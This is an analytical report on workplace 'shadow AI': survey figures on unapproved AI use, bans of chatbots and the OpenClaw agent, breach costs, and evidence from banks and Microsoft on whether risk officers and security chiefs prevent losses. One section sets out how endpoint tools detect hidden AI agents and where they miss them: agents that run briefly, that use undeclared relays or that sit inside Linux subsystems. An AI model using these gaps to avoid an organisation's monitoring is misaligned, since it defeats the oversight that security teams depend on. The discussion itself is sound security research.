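Results also depend on how often people must use unapproved AI to be counted. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 52% of knowledge workers said they had used AI for their job without explicit approval from IT or security, but only 24% did so regularly. In Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, 71% of employees had used unapproved consumer tools at some point and 51% did so every week. Ricoh, which sells office equipment and workplace software,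 found that 45% used non-approved tools at least monthly to work faster, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026).

Some percentages leave out everyone who doesn't use AI. The title of PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) is misleading because the 66% is a share of those who had ever used AI for their job. *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), from SHRM, an association of human resources staff, found that 41% of workers use AI in their work. If PagerDuty's rate held for them, about 27% of all workers would have broken a rule (0.66 × 0.41). This is a rough calculation across two quite different samples, but it matches the 27% that the password-software company 1Password published in 2025.

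The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG ran the largest survey, of 48,000 people, in 2025. In it, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026). That is slightly different from using unapproved tools, because it could include pasting customer records into an approved chatbot but would not include using an unapproved chatbot at a company with no policy.

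The use of unapproved AI also varies by country. In Okta's survey, 67% of American workers had used it, but only 31% in France and 32% in Germany. If Okta split its workers across countries as it split its whole sample, the French and German figures rest on about 50 people each and could be off by 13 points either way. The gap with the United States is still too large to explain by chance. Differences between countries may partly explain why BlackFog, a security vendor that surveyed only Britain and the United States, found 49% (IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026)), while Lenovo, the computer maker, found between a fifth and a third in 12 countries that same winter (Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) found 34% among professionals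 in 62 countries.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 31,000 people; share is of AI users | Bring their own AI tools to work | 78% | AI assistants |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 48,000 people; share is of employees | Have used AI in ways that break their employer's policies | 44% | Consulting |
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 employed Americans | Use AI tools their employer hasn't approved | 59% | Security news |
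| 1Password, 2025 | Office workers | Have used AI tools their company hasn't approved | 27% | Password software |
| Lenovo, winter 2025–26 | 6,000 full-time staff of organisations with at least 1,000 workers | Use AI outside the IT department's oversight | 20–33% | Computers and IT services |
| BlackFog, January 2026 | 2,000 staff of companies with more than 500 employees | Use AI tools their employer hasn't approved | 49% | Security software |
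| Okta, March 2026 | 492 knowledge workers, all AI users | Have ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval | 52% | Identity software |
| Thomson Reuters, spring 2026 | 1,816 legal, tax and finance professionals | Use AI tools their organisation hasn't sanctioned | 34% | Software for professionals |
| PagerDuty, April 2026 | 1,250 office staff outside IT at companies with $500m or more in revenue; share is of AI users | Have used AI at work believing company policy forbade it | 66% | Software for handling IT failures |
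| Ricoh, 2026 | Workers | Use non-approved AI tools at least monthly to work faster | 45% | Office equipment and software |

Microsoft and LinkedIn's 78% figure is now mainly of historical interest. It covers only employees who used AI, though people still quote it as though it covered all employees. It also dates from 2024, when many employers had no AI tool of their own to offer. Some employers still don't. In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, 76% used AI tools they had found themselves, and 52% said their employer supplied either nothing or only free public tools (Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*).

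Each row comes from a different question, so the table can't show whether shadow AI is growing. It's also unclear whether the figures are too high or too low. Most sponsors sell something that a high figure helps to promote, but 61% of the employees in the Melbourne survey had avoided revealing their AI use, and some of them may have hidden it from the pollsters too.

PagerDuty came closest to asking about bans, since its respondents believed that company policy forbade what they did. It also reports that 48% of the rule-breakers had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. Taken literally, that is about 32% of all the office staff who had used AI at work (0.66 × 0.48), a high share for companies where 87% of staff thought leaders trusted them to choose their own AI tools. Some respondents may have counted informal reprimands, such as a stern email. PagerDuty doesn't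 report whether employees stopped after facing consequences, which is what a supporter of bans would most want to know.

### Who uses unapproved tools, and why

Senior people are often the heaviest users. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* describes a survey by TrustedTech, an IT company, in which 65% of decision-makers used shadow AI, compared with 31% of other staff. BlackFog found a similar gap in attitudes, with 69% of top executives putting speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff.

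Executives may simply use AI more than other employees. It is also unclear what "unapproved" means for someone who approves other people's tools and never thought to ask the IT department about their own. The sample of 1,003 American employees must have included few executives, so the 93% figure is shaky. But three surveys show the same pattern, and the dispute is not just between careless staff and careful managers.

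That is awkward for anyone who wants the chief executive to hear appeals against a veto, because the chief executive may be using a banned chatbot. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed that their company had different AI rules for leaders or applied the rules to them differently.

Employees who use unapproved AI tools mostly cite convenience. Among the workers Okta surveyed, 80% cited the ease of using their own accounts, 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal, 57% found the approval process too slow or difficult, and 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. Only 6% hadn't known they needed approval. In Ricoh's survey, 53% blamed approved tools that create extra work and friction. These answers fit the idea of a compliance budget.

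It supports the case for approved routes, but less strongly than supporters tend to assume. A faster review would help with the 57%, and a better tool with the 49%. Neither would do much about people who prefer an account they already have open or a habit that a whole team shares. According to TrustedTech, some senior staff may even avoid approved tools because they expect the company to track what they type. That monitoring is what makes an approved route safe.

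For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 senior people at 27 Australian operators of telecoms, energy and water systems between December 2025 and April 2026. People at 26 of the operators described shadow AI as common, and one estimated that 80 or 90% of staff used it. They mentioned deadlines, databases from the 1980s, and planning cycles of four or five years that left no money for an official tool. Some employees took their executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment. One interviewee had used shadow AI to prepare a technical report.

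At several operators, staff had started using ChatGPT before any policy existed, and many kept using it after the company bought Microsoft Copilot, particularly where they found Copilot less capable or harder to access. The interviewees still thought that supplying an approved tool reduced the risk, and most preferred it to blocking.

### What monitoring can see

Monitoring doesn't rely on employees to admit what they do, but it misses a lot. Many of the Australian operators run software that checks data leaving the company, and at one of them it raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. The software flags suspicious uploads from company machines, so it doesn't detect an employee who photographs the screen and sends the picture to a chatbot at home.

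Agents are harder to spot than chatbots. A chatbot runs in a browser, where the security team can see which sites people visit. Many agents run as programs on the employee's computer and connect to an AI provider over an encrypted link, which may pass through a network shared by thousands of unrelated websites. Some use a model stored on the computer and produce no outside traffic.

Canale and Soulis tested how much a security team could see by examining the computer instead of the network. From outside, an agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, as an ordinary software installer does. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that isn't AI, and that nobody can tell the two apart by watching behaviour alone.

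The researchers built 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, and ran the set five times on one Windows computer. Two detection rules based only on behaviour flagged every harmless twin as an agent. The researchers' tool, Agent Detector, also checks which company a program connects to, what is in its settings files and which products are installed. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs.

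The tool can miss agents that run only briefly, because it works out who owns a shared address from a list of recently visited names that Windows keeps for only one to five minutes. An agent that worked on and off appeared in about one scan in three. The tool scans once an hour, so all eight scans in a working day would miss such an agent only about 4% of the time (⅔ to the eighth power), if the scans are independent. But an agent that runs once for a few minutes will usually go undetected. The tool also misses agents that connect through an undeclared relay and those inside a Linux system running within Windows. The experiment used one computer and invented agents, so it can show which kinds of evidence fail, but it can't give a detection rate for a real company.

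Counts from real machines exist mainly for software developers. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server, a connector that gives an agent access to a tool or data source. Some of these connectors were missing from the company's central inventory, though the count doesn't show what share the company had approved. The same vendor says security programmes see roughly a third of their organisation's AI, but Okta found that 90% of executives were confident they knew which AI tools their staff were using.

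The Australian interviewees reported no shadow agents, only people typing into chatbots. These cautious utilities may have had none that winter. But the interviewees were mostly senior managers, and some admitted that their administrators could install anything without asking, so they might not have known about any agents in use.

The retailer therefore can't count on finding a home-made refund agent by watching its network. A clerk's agent would log in as the clerk, so an unusual number of refunds at 3 a.m. would be a better clue than anything in the network traffic. This makes a veto that depends on catching people weaker than one the payment system enforces.

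### The chatbot bans of 2023

Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Several large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, had restricted ChatGPT a few months earlier. Samsung announced its own model, Gauss, in November 2023. In 2024 JPMorgan began giving employees an in-house assistant, which about 200,000 of them could use by 2025. Both companies used their restrictions as a stopgap until they had a version they could control, much as IBM had done with Dropbox.

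Supporters of approved routes see these cases as evidence that bans don't last. A security chief could answer that the bans worked because they stopped the uploads for a year or so while the companies built something safer. Nobody can check this, because neither company is known to have published figures on how many staff used chatbots before, during and after the ban.

The best before-and-after evidence comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority acted against it at the end of March 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Over the same period, more people in Italy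 used Tor and other tools for getting round blocks.

The block sharply reduced programmers' output for two days, and then many people seem to have found a way around it. But output is an indirect measure of ChatGPT use, and some of the recovery may have come from programmers going back to working without it. Nobody in Italy risked their job by using Tor, whereas an employer can threaten dismissal and controls the computer.

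Only one of the 27 Australian operators reported no shadow AI, and its interviewee credited early, comprehensive blocking. The operator had shut off public chatbots soon after they became popular, before staff had formed the habit of using them. This is the most direct evidence for bans, but it is one person's account, and that person couldn't see employees' phones. Interviewees elsewhere warned that blocking moves the use to personal devices, where, one said, "we can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations".

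All 27 operators in the same interviews had blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, on government advice. Interviewees said their staff informally used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok and other tools, but Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues do not list DeepSeek among them. DeepSeek may have had few Australian users in the first place, but banning one product may also work well when several others do the same job. That would help a security team forbid a particular model, but would do little to help it forbid chatbots altogether.

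Surveys suggest that a ban would stop some employees from using AI but not others. In TrustedTech's survey, nearly a third of employees said they would keep using AI tools despite a ban and the risk of discipline. Opponents of bans quote that figure, but it implies that around two-thirds would not continue, or at least would not admit to it. In PagerDuty's survey, 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk a refusal, while the majority would not.

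A higher figure, 48%, comes from Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software (Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026)). The figure is hard to interpret because Teramind surveyed 300 security leaders, who are in a poor position to know what employees would do, and because its finding that 69% of senior leaders and 37% of staff put speed first exactly matches BlackFog's earlier result.

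### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that works directly on a person's computer, where it browses the web, edits files and runs commands. In early 2026 it gained 250,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, in 60 days. Researchers disclosed seven security flaws in quick succession. The worst let an attacker strike within milliseconds of the user opening a malicious web page, according to TechRepublic's *OpenClaw, the Fastest-Adopted Software Ever, Is Also a Security Blind Spot*.

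Companies reacted within weeks. Jason Grad told his startup's 20 employees to keep OpenClaw "off all company hardware and away from work-linked accounts" (WIRED, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*). He sent the warning on 26 January, before any of them had installed it (Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears*). The South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun also banned or restricted it (OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks*, 2026). Kakao's notice covered its corporate network and work devices (Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*).

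According to WIRED, a Meta executive warned his staff that he might fire anyone who ran OpenClaw on the laptop they normally used for work. Many accounts say that Meta banned the agent, but WIRED describes only this executive's warning to his team. Meta had just begun to rate its staff on their "AI-driven impact", so the company was encouraging AI use while one of its executives restricted it.

These restrictions differ from the 2023 bans in two ways that help security teams. Some came before staff had started using the tool, as at the Australian operator that blocked chatbots early. Agents also need access to company systems to be useful. A chatbot can help with an email that an employee has typed out from memory, but an agent on a home computer can't issue refunds without access to the payment system. The company controls that access, so it has more ways to enforce a ban than it had with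 ChatGPT.

This advantage depends on how well the company manages logins. Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* points out that employees' personal devices often store settings for connecting to the company's network, as well as browser sessions for email and internal tools. An attacker who hijacks the agent gets those too. If a company bans OpenClaw from work laptops but lets staff open the payment system from any browser, the ban protects only the safer machines, and an agent on a personal device may still have access to the payment system.

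In *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, published by the AI security firm Adversa, Sergey (2026) argues against bans by comparing them with some firms' ChatGPT bans in 2023, which employees tried to get around. TechRepublic draws the same lesson from cloud services and mobile phones. Both arguments are analogies, and none of these reports counts OpenClaw installations before and after a restriction. The evidence that bans fail is therefore no stronger than the evidence for a security chief's belief that the threat of dismissal worked.

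### What shadow AI costs

Bans are only worth enforcing if shadow AI does real damage. The usual evidence that it does is IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, in which one in five breached organisations reported a breach involving shadow AI. Canale and Soulis report that the average breach cost $670,000 more at organisations where shadow AI was common, and that only 37% of the breached organisations had a policy for managing AI or finding unapproved tools.

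The $670,000 is a difference between two groups of organisations, which may differ in other ways. Companies with a lot of shadow AI may be larger, hold more customer data or have weaker security, any of which would make a breach more expensive. The measure is also unreliable at the low end, because a company that never looks for shadow AI will report little of it. Journal of Accountancy describes the figure as the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI instead of approved AI, which is a stronger claim than a comparison of organisations can support.

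The one-in-five figure is also hard to interpret, because IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach. If nearly every company has some shadow AI, as most of the surveys suggest, then finding it in a fifth of breaches doesn't show that it makes a breach more likely. To show that, IBM would need to compare these organisations with companies that have no shadow AI, or at least with companies that had not been breached. To show that a ban saves money, it would need to compare companies that ban AI tools with companies that don't.

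The Australian operators had seen little harm. Their staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory documents to public chatbots, and one case was a privacy breach, but several interviewees described the incidents as minor, and no operator reported a disaster. Supporters of speed can fairly cite this, but Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues read it as a sign that managers were getting used to small breaches because nothing terrible had followed. NASA's managers got used to soot in the shuttle's booster joints in much the same way before the Challenger disaster. Most such habits never end in disaster, though, and the interviews don't show whether this one would.

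### An experiment that could answer it

A large company could test bans by assigning its departments at random to four groups. One would get a block on public AI tools, another an approved tool, a third both, and the last neither. After six months, the company would compare how many people in each group used unapproved tools.

A survey of shadow AI would have to ask about forbidden tools without requiring anyone to confess. In a list experiment, half the staff in each group read four harmless statements, such as "I ate lunch at my desk this week", and report only how many are true of them. The other half get the same list plus "I used an AI tool that the company forbids". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% have used a forbidden tool. Device records and data-leak alerts would provide a check on the answers, and the gap between the records and the answers would show how much use had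 moved to personal phones.

The number of people needed is manageable. To detect a fall in use from 50% to 40% with a direct question, the company would need about 385 people per group if it assigned each person separately. But it has to assign whole departments together, because colleagues copy each other. With departments of 50 whose members are moderately alike (an intra-class correlation of 0.05), it would need about three and a half times as many people, or some 1,300 per group and 5,300 in all. The list method would need several times more, since each answer carries less information, so only a very large company could rely on it alone.

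If the block cut total use, including on phones, security teams would have good evidence that a veto can work. If the approved tool worked as well without a block, that would support approved routes much more strongly than the interviews can. If neither made a difference, the retailer would do better to spend its money on limits in the payment system. A CISO would be most reluctant to approve the group with no block and no approved tool, because any leak there would come from an experiment the CISO had agreed to.

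## Do stronger risk functions prevent losses?

Keeping an AI agent out of a company helps only if the people who refuse it are good at spotting disasters. The best evidence on this comes from banks, because they have employed chief risk officers for decades and listed banks' share prices show how bad their worst days were.

### Scoring 72 banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in the *Journal of Finance* the following year, scored the risk functions of 72 listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They based the score on six items from the companies' public filings for 1994 to 2009. Four items measured whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared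 with the chief executive's. The other two measured whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance and whether the committee met more often than average.

The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 13 days). The typical bank's shares fell 4.7% on such a day.

Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008. A bank that scored one standard deviation above the average had about 11% less tail risk and an 89% higher return on assets, relative to the average. Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution with the crisis figures because they don't account for every difference between the banks.

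From 1995 to 2010, the effect was smaller in the simplest comparison, at 5.4%, and was 13.2% when each bank was compared with itself in other years. The typical share-price loss on a very bad day would fall from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, which is a worthwhile reduction but far from enough to prevent disasters.

It is also unclear how the strong risk functions helped. They seemed at first to have kept their banks out of risky mortgage securities, but the link faded once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of these securities. They also split the score into the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight, and neither part alone explained a bank's tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. A company that wanted to copy the safer banks therefore wouldn't know which feature to copy. None of the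 six items records whether the risk officer could stop a trade, so the study doesn't test the effect of a veto.

### Cautious banks and strong risk officers

A cautious bank might take few risks and also hire a powerful risk officer, without the officer preventing any losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions more than others afterwards. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed, and that attitude could explain both how much risk it takes and how strong its risk function is.

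Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for a fixed attitude to risk, but not for a change in attitude. For example, a new chief executive might sell the risky assets and promote the risk officer in the same year. The study therefore looked for changes in a bank's risk function that did not start with the bank. It predicted part of each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. That predicted part was still associated with lower tail risk.

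The method assumes that what similar-sized banks did around 1999 affected a bank's later losses only through that bank's risk function. But banks of similar size often do similar business, so the same pressures may have affected both what the other banks did and the bank's own losses. The prediction was also only moderately strong, and in the test on the longer period it fell just short of the usual rule of thumb for reliability. A further test, which allowed for past losses affecting both current risk and the current score, led to the same conclusion. That test's built-in check of its assumptions gave a perfect result, which often means the check had too little power to find a problem.

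Ellul and Yerramilli think that risk officers restrain their banks, and that changing attitudes to risk affect both the strength of a bank's risk function and how much risk it takes. They think these two effects are very hard to separate, and don't claim to have settled the question.

### Banks that had no choice

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created conditions close to an experiment by requiring listed banks with at least $10bn in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50bn to have a chief risk officer as well. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, compares the banks that had to change with those that already complied, before and after the change. It also compares banks just above the $10bn threshold with banks just below it.

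*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), the researchers' CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of their work, reports results from 120 versions of the test. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14% and did not change significantly in the rest. Chance alone would produce about that many significant falls.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that a title and a committee make a bank safer. It is weaker evidence about disasters, because the data end in 2018 and no banking crisis like that of 2008 struck between the law and then. Ellul and Yerramilli found the strongest effects during the crisis. An earlier version of the paper, Balasubramanyan and colleagues' *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), also found that risk fell after the law passed, but it fell at banks that already complied too, so the new committees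 don't explain the drop.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) compares banks that chose to have a risk committee with banks that were required to have one. The banks that were required to have one became no safer. Banks that set one up voluntarily had lower tail risk, though their shares were more volatile day to day, and those whose committees had more risk expertise also had fewer bad loans. In interviews, the chairs of 14 risk committees described doing real monitoring but said they spent much of their time on tasks that regulators required. On this evidence, risk expertise helps banks that want it, but requiring a committee may do little to make reluctant banks safer.

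Risk officers may even lead companies to take more risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, 2017) found that among the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010, those with a chief risk officer held more of the riskiest derivatives. The paper offers two explanations. Risk managers had lost influence in the boom of the 1990s and regained it by promising to maximise returns for a given level of risk rather than to reduce risk. Other managers may also have felt free to worry less about risk once an executive was in charge of it.

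The University of Toronto's account of the study cites JPMorgan, whose credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008. This is weak evidence, because the world market for the most common kind of credit derivative grew about eighteenfold over the same period. The comparison across 157 banks is stronger evidence, but a bank that planned to trade more derivatives had a good reason to appoint a risk officer first.

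Whom a risk officer reports to may matter more than the officer's job title. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined reporting lines at about 85 North American banks. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and profits than the rest, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse. Most other features they examined made no significant difference. The sample is small, and they say they had no valid way to rule out hidden differences between the banks.

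### When an independent officer is ignored

*Financial Risk Management*, a 2009 paper by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, uses a model to explain why a risk officer with real independence might still fail to restrain anyone. In the model, a trader picks an investment and a risk manager approves or rejects it. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, and so prefers the riskier choice.

The model also applies to the refund agent. Suppose the head of customer service can propose a modest version with a low cap on refunds or a bold version with no cap. Only one will succeed. A pilot suggests the modest version will succeed, and pilots are right 70% of the time. The head of customer service gets a bonus if the chosen version succeeds and loses nothing if it fails.

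If nobody reviews the proposal, the modest version earns the manager a bonus 70% of the time and the bold one 30%, so the manager proposes the bold one if its bonus is more than 2.3 times as large (70/30). Now add a CISO who is more likely to approve versions with a higher chance of success, for example approving the modest one 70% of the time and the bold one 30%. The manager's chance of a bonus is then 49% with the modest version (0.7 × 0.7) and 9% with the bold one (0.3 × 0.3), so the manager proposes the bold one only if its bonus is more than 5.4 times as large.

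| Who checks the proposal | Bold bonus needed to make the manager defy the pilot |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.3 times the modest one |
| An independent CISO | 5.4 times |
| A CISO who gains twice as much if the bold version succeeds | 2.7 times |
| An independent CISO, but pilots are right only 60% of the time | 2.25 times |

So the CISO changes what the manager proposes, and may rarely have to refuse anything. But most of this effect disappears if the CISO shares in the gains or if the evidence is poor. It also disappears if the manager's bonus is big enough, however independent the CISO is. For example, a retailer would still get the bold version if it promised its head of customer service ten times the reward for it.

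Landier and colleagues propose charging more for a choice that goes against the evidence. In a bank, that means charging the trading desk more for the money it uses. UBS, the Swiss bank that lost heavily on mortgages, passed its cheap funding on to its traders without adjusting the rate for how they used it. The retailer could charge the customer service budget each year for the bold version's possible losses, as an insurer would.

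They add that traders can buy off a risk manager without paying a bribe, by offering a well-paid job on the trading side.

### HBOS and the London Whale

The British bank HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and was saved by a takeover by Lloyds and a government rescue. Its corporate lending division wrote off £25bn over the next few years, about a fifth of its loans. In 2013, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that the central risk function had lower status than the divisions that made the loans. Its successive heads lacked experience in risk management and knew their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank, which is the career favour in Landier and colleagues' model. The Commission judged that senior managers had designed the function to be weak.

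Paul Moore, who ran regulatory risk at HBOS, said he had warned the board that the bank's controls were not keeping up with its sales culture. He lost his job in 2004, and his successor came from sales. HBOS pointed out that the accounting firm KPMG had investigated Moore's complaints and rejected them.

JPMorgan had a strong reputation for managing risk and came through the 2008 crisis better than most of its rivals. It had a chief risk officer and a risk committee. But in 2012 its investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2bn on credit derivatives in the "London Whale" trades.

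A US Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that the office had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In January its trades pushed the whole bank over a limit, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase. Days later the office adopted a new risk model that cut its measured risk by about half. The bank's own inquiry found that staff copied figures by hand into the spreadsheets that ran the model, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which understated the risk. It also found that the office's risk staff were not independent enough of the traders. Regulators in the United States and Britain fined the bank $920m.

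The board's committee was not much of a safeguard either. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* says its members included a museum president, an industrial chief executive and an investor who had last worked on Wall Street in 1985. The investor would probably still have earned the bank the point for financial experience on Ellul and Yerramilli's index.

A big loss doesn't prove that a risk function failed, as Stulz argues in *Risk Management Failures* (2022). Managers may have understood a risk, taken it for good reasons and been unlucky. If the retailer's agent has a 2% chance of a $40m loss and the loss arrives in its first year, the decision to launch may still have been right. However, the official inquiries into HBOS and JPMorgan found fault with how people made decisions, regardless of the results. But banks that have weak risk functions and get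 lucky don't face inquiries, so these cases can't show how much a strong risk function would have saved.

### Security chiefs and breaches

The evidence on CISOs is thinner and of lower quality. In 2014 the trade magazine *CSO* published figures from a PwC survey. Companies whose CISO reported to the head of IT had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. People still use these figures to argue for moving the CISO out of IT. But the companies estimated their own losses, and those whose CISO reports to the chief executive probably also differ in size, industry and how seriously they take security.

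Academic studies have had conflicting results. Juhee Kwon and colleagues found in 2013 that companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to report a breach. Julia Higgs and colleagues found in 2016 that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report one, although the gap shrank as the committees got older. Companies may set up such a committee because they expect trouble, and a new committee may also uncover breaches that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

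That last possibility is a problem for any study of this kind. Investors can see a bank's share price fall whether or not its risk officer is competent, but a breach enters the statistics only if somebody finds it and the company reports it. A better security team can therefore make a company's record look worse by finding more breaches.

### Microsoft since 2016

Microsoft is a useful case because it had taken security more seriously than most software companies since Bill Gates ordered a security programme in 2002. In June 2024 ProPublica reported that Andrew Harris, a Microsoft security specialist, had found a dangerous weakness in 2016 in a product that lets staff log in once to reach many programs. An intruder who had taken over a company's login server could forge credentials and, posing as any employee, read the company's cloud files and emails almost without trace.

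Harris pressed colleagues for several years to warn customers, who could have protected themselves by switching off the single login. According to ProPublica, the staff who handled reports of flaws decided that this one didn't meet their criteria, partly because an intruder could use it only after breaking in. Product managers feared that a warning would alert hackers and endanger a large government cloud contract. Harris left in August 2020. Months later it emerged that the Russian hackers who had broken into SolarWinds' customers had used the weakness against American government agencies. Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's account and said that protecting customers was always its highest priority.

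Microsoft's release review had no launch to block in this case, because customers had been using the product for years. Someone had to decide to issue a warning that would hurt sales, and the people best placed to issue it were selling the product. Similarly, a CISO who can block the launch of the refund agent may have no power when somebody finds a flaw in it six months later, so the power to switch it off matters at least as much.

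In a separate attack in 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel of officials and industry experts, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". The key dated from 2016 and should have been retired in 2021. Microsoft hadn't noticed the theft, which the State Department detected with the help of logs that it paid extra for. Microsoft had also published an explanation of how the hackers got the key, then found that it lacked evidence for that explanation. It corrected the explanation only months later, after repeated questions from the Board.

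On 3 May 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote to all staff that if they faced a choice between security and another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security". Microsoft tied part of senior executives' pay to security goals, appointed deputy CISOs for its product groups and added security to every employee's performance review.

The first public test came 17 days later, when Microsoft announced Recall, an AI feature that regularly took screenshots of a user's activity and made them searchable. Outside researchers quickly showed that an intruder could copy the whole record. Microsoft postponed the launch, made the feature optional and encrypted the data, then released Recall widely in April 2025. Supporters of Nadella's instruction can say it worked because Microsoft delayed a launch for security, but outsiders found the problem, and nobody inside the company had stopped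 the feature before the announcement.

Later reports are also mixed. In April 2025 Microsoft said five of the 28 objectives in its security programme were nearly complete. That July, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first fix for a flaw proved incomplete. That month ProPublica also reported that engineers in China were helping to maintain Defense Department systems, supervised by American escorts who often lacked the skills to check their work. Microsoft stopped the practice within days.

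The pay rule had a modest effect on Nadella's pay. He asked Microsoft's board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024, and he received $5.2m, about half of what he would otherwise have earned. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1m. The Cyber Safety Review Board has not gone back to check on Microsoft's culture, since the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

### From banks to agents

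The bank findings that depend on incentives should apply fairly directly to AI agents. A security team whose head reports to the agent's sponsor, hopes for a job in the sponsor's department or shares the sponsor's savings target is in the same position as HBOS's risk managers. Appointing a "chief AI risk officer" to satisfy a regulator or a customer will probably do as little as the committees that Dodd-Frank required, and other managers may become less careful because managing risk is now somebody else's job.

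The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over from banks to AI agents. A bank's risk officer has decades of data on loan defaults and market prices, while a CISO has hardly any history for an agent. The CISO also faces people who deliberately look for the agent's weaknesses, whereas borrowers aren't trying to default. Landier and colleagues' model suggests that poor information is what most weakens an independent officer, as the fall from 5.4 to 2.25 shows.

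People at JPMorgan were alerted when they exceeded their risk limits, and they went further anyway. A CISO has an advantage here, because a cap in the payment system blocks any refund above it. But someone can still raise the cap, and at JPMorgan even the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in a limit.

### Data that could settle it

Since December 2023, American listed companies have had to describe in their annual reports which managers are responsible for cyber risk and how they inform the board. They must also disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Researchers could use these disclosures to score CISOs as Ellul and Yerramilli scored risk officers. They would need several years of data, because few companies report a material incident each year. They would also have to separate the effect of a strong security team from the effect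 of a cautious company.

New York offers a better way to test this. Since 2017 its financial regulator has required firms to appoint a CISO who reports to the board, but it exempts the smallest firms. Exempt firms must still report incidents, so the regulator could compare firms just above the size threshold with those just below it, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues did with banks. If 2% of firms reported a serious incident each year and a CISO halved that rate, detecting the difference would take about 2,300 firms on each side of the threshold, or fewer firms followed for several years.

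Neither source covers agents separately or includes projects that a security team refused. A large company could collect both kinds of data itself. It would record the security team's estimate of the danger for every proposed agent before the decision, then let a few randomly chosen refused agents run for three months under a cap of, say, $1,000. If those agents lost no more than the approved ones, the refusals were costing the company savings without reducing small losses. A $1,000 trial can also reveal a vulnerability that would have cost $40m without the cap, but only if somebody tries to exploit it.

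## Does faster deployment mean more failures?

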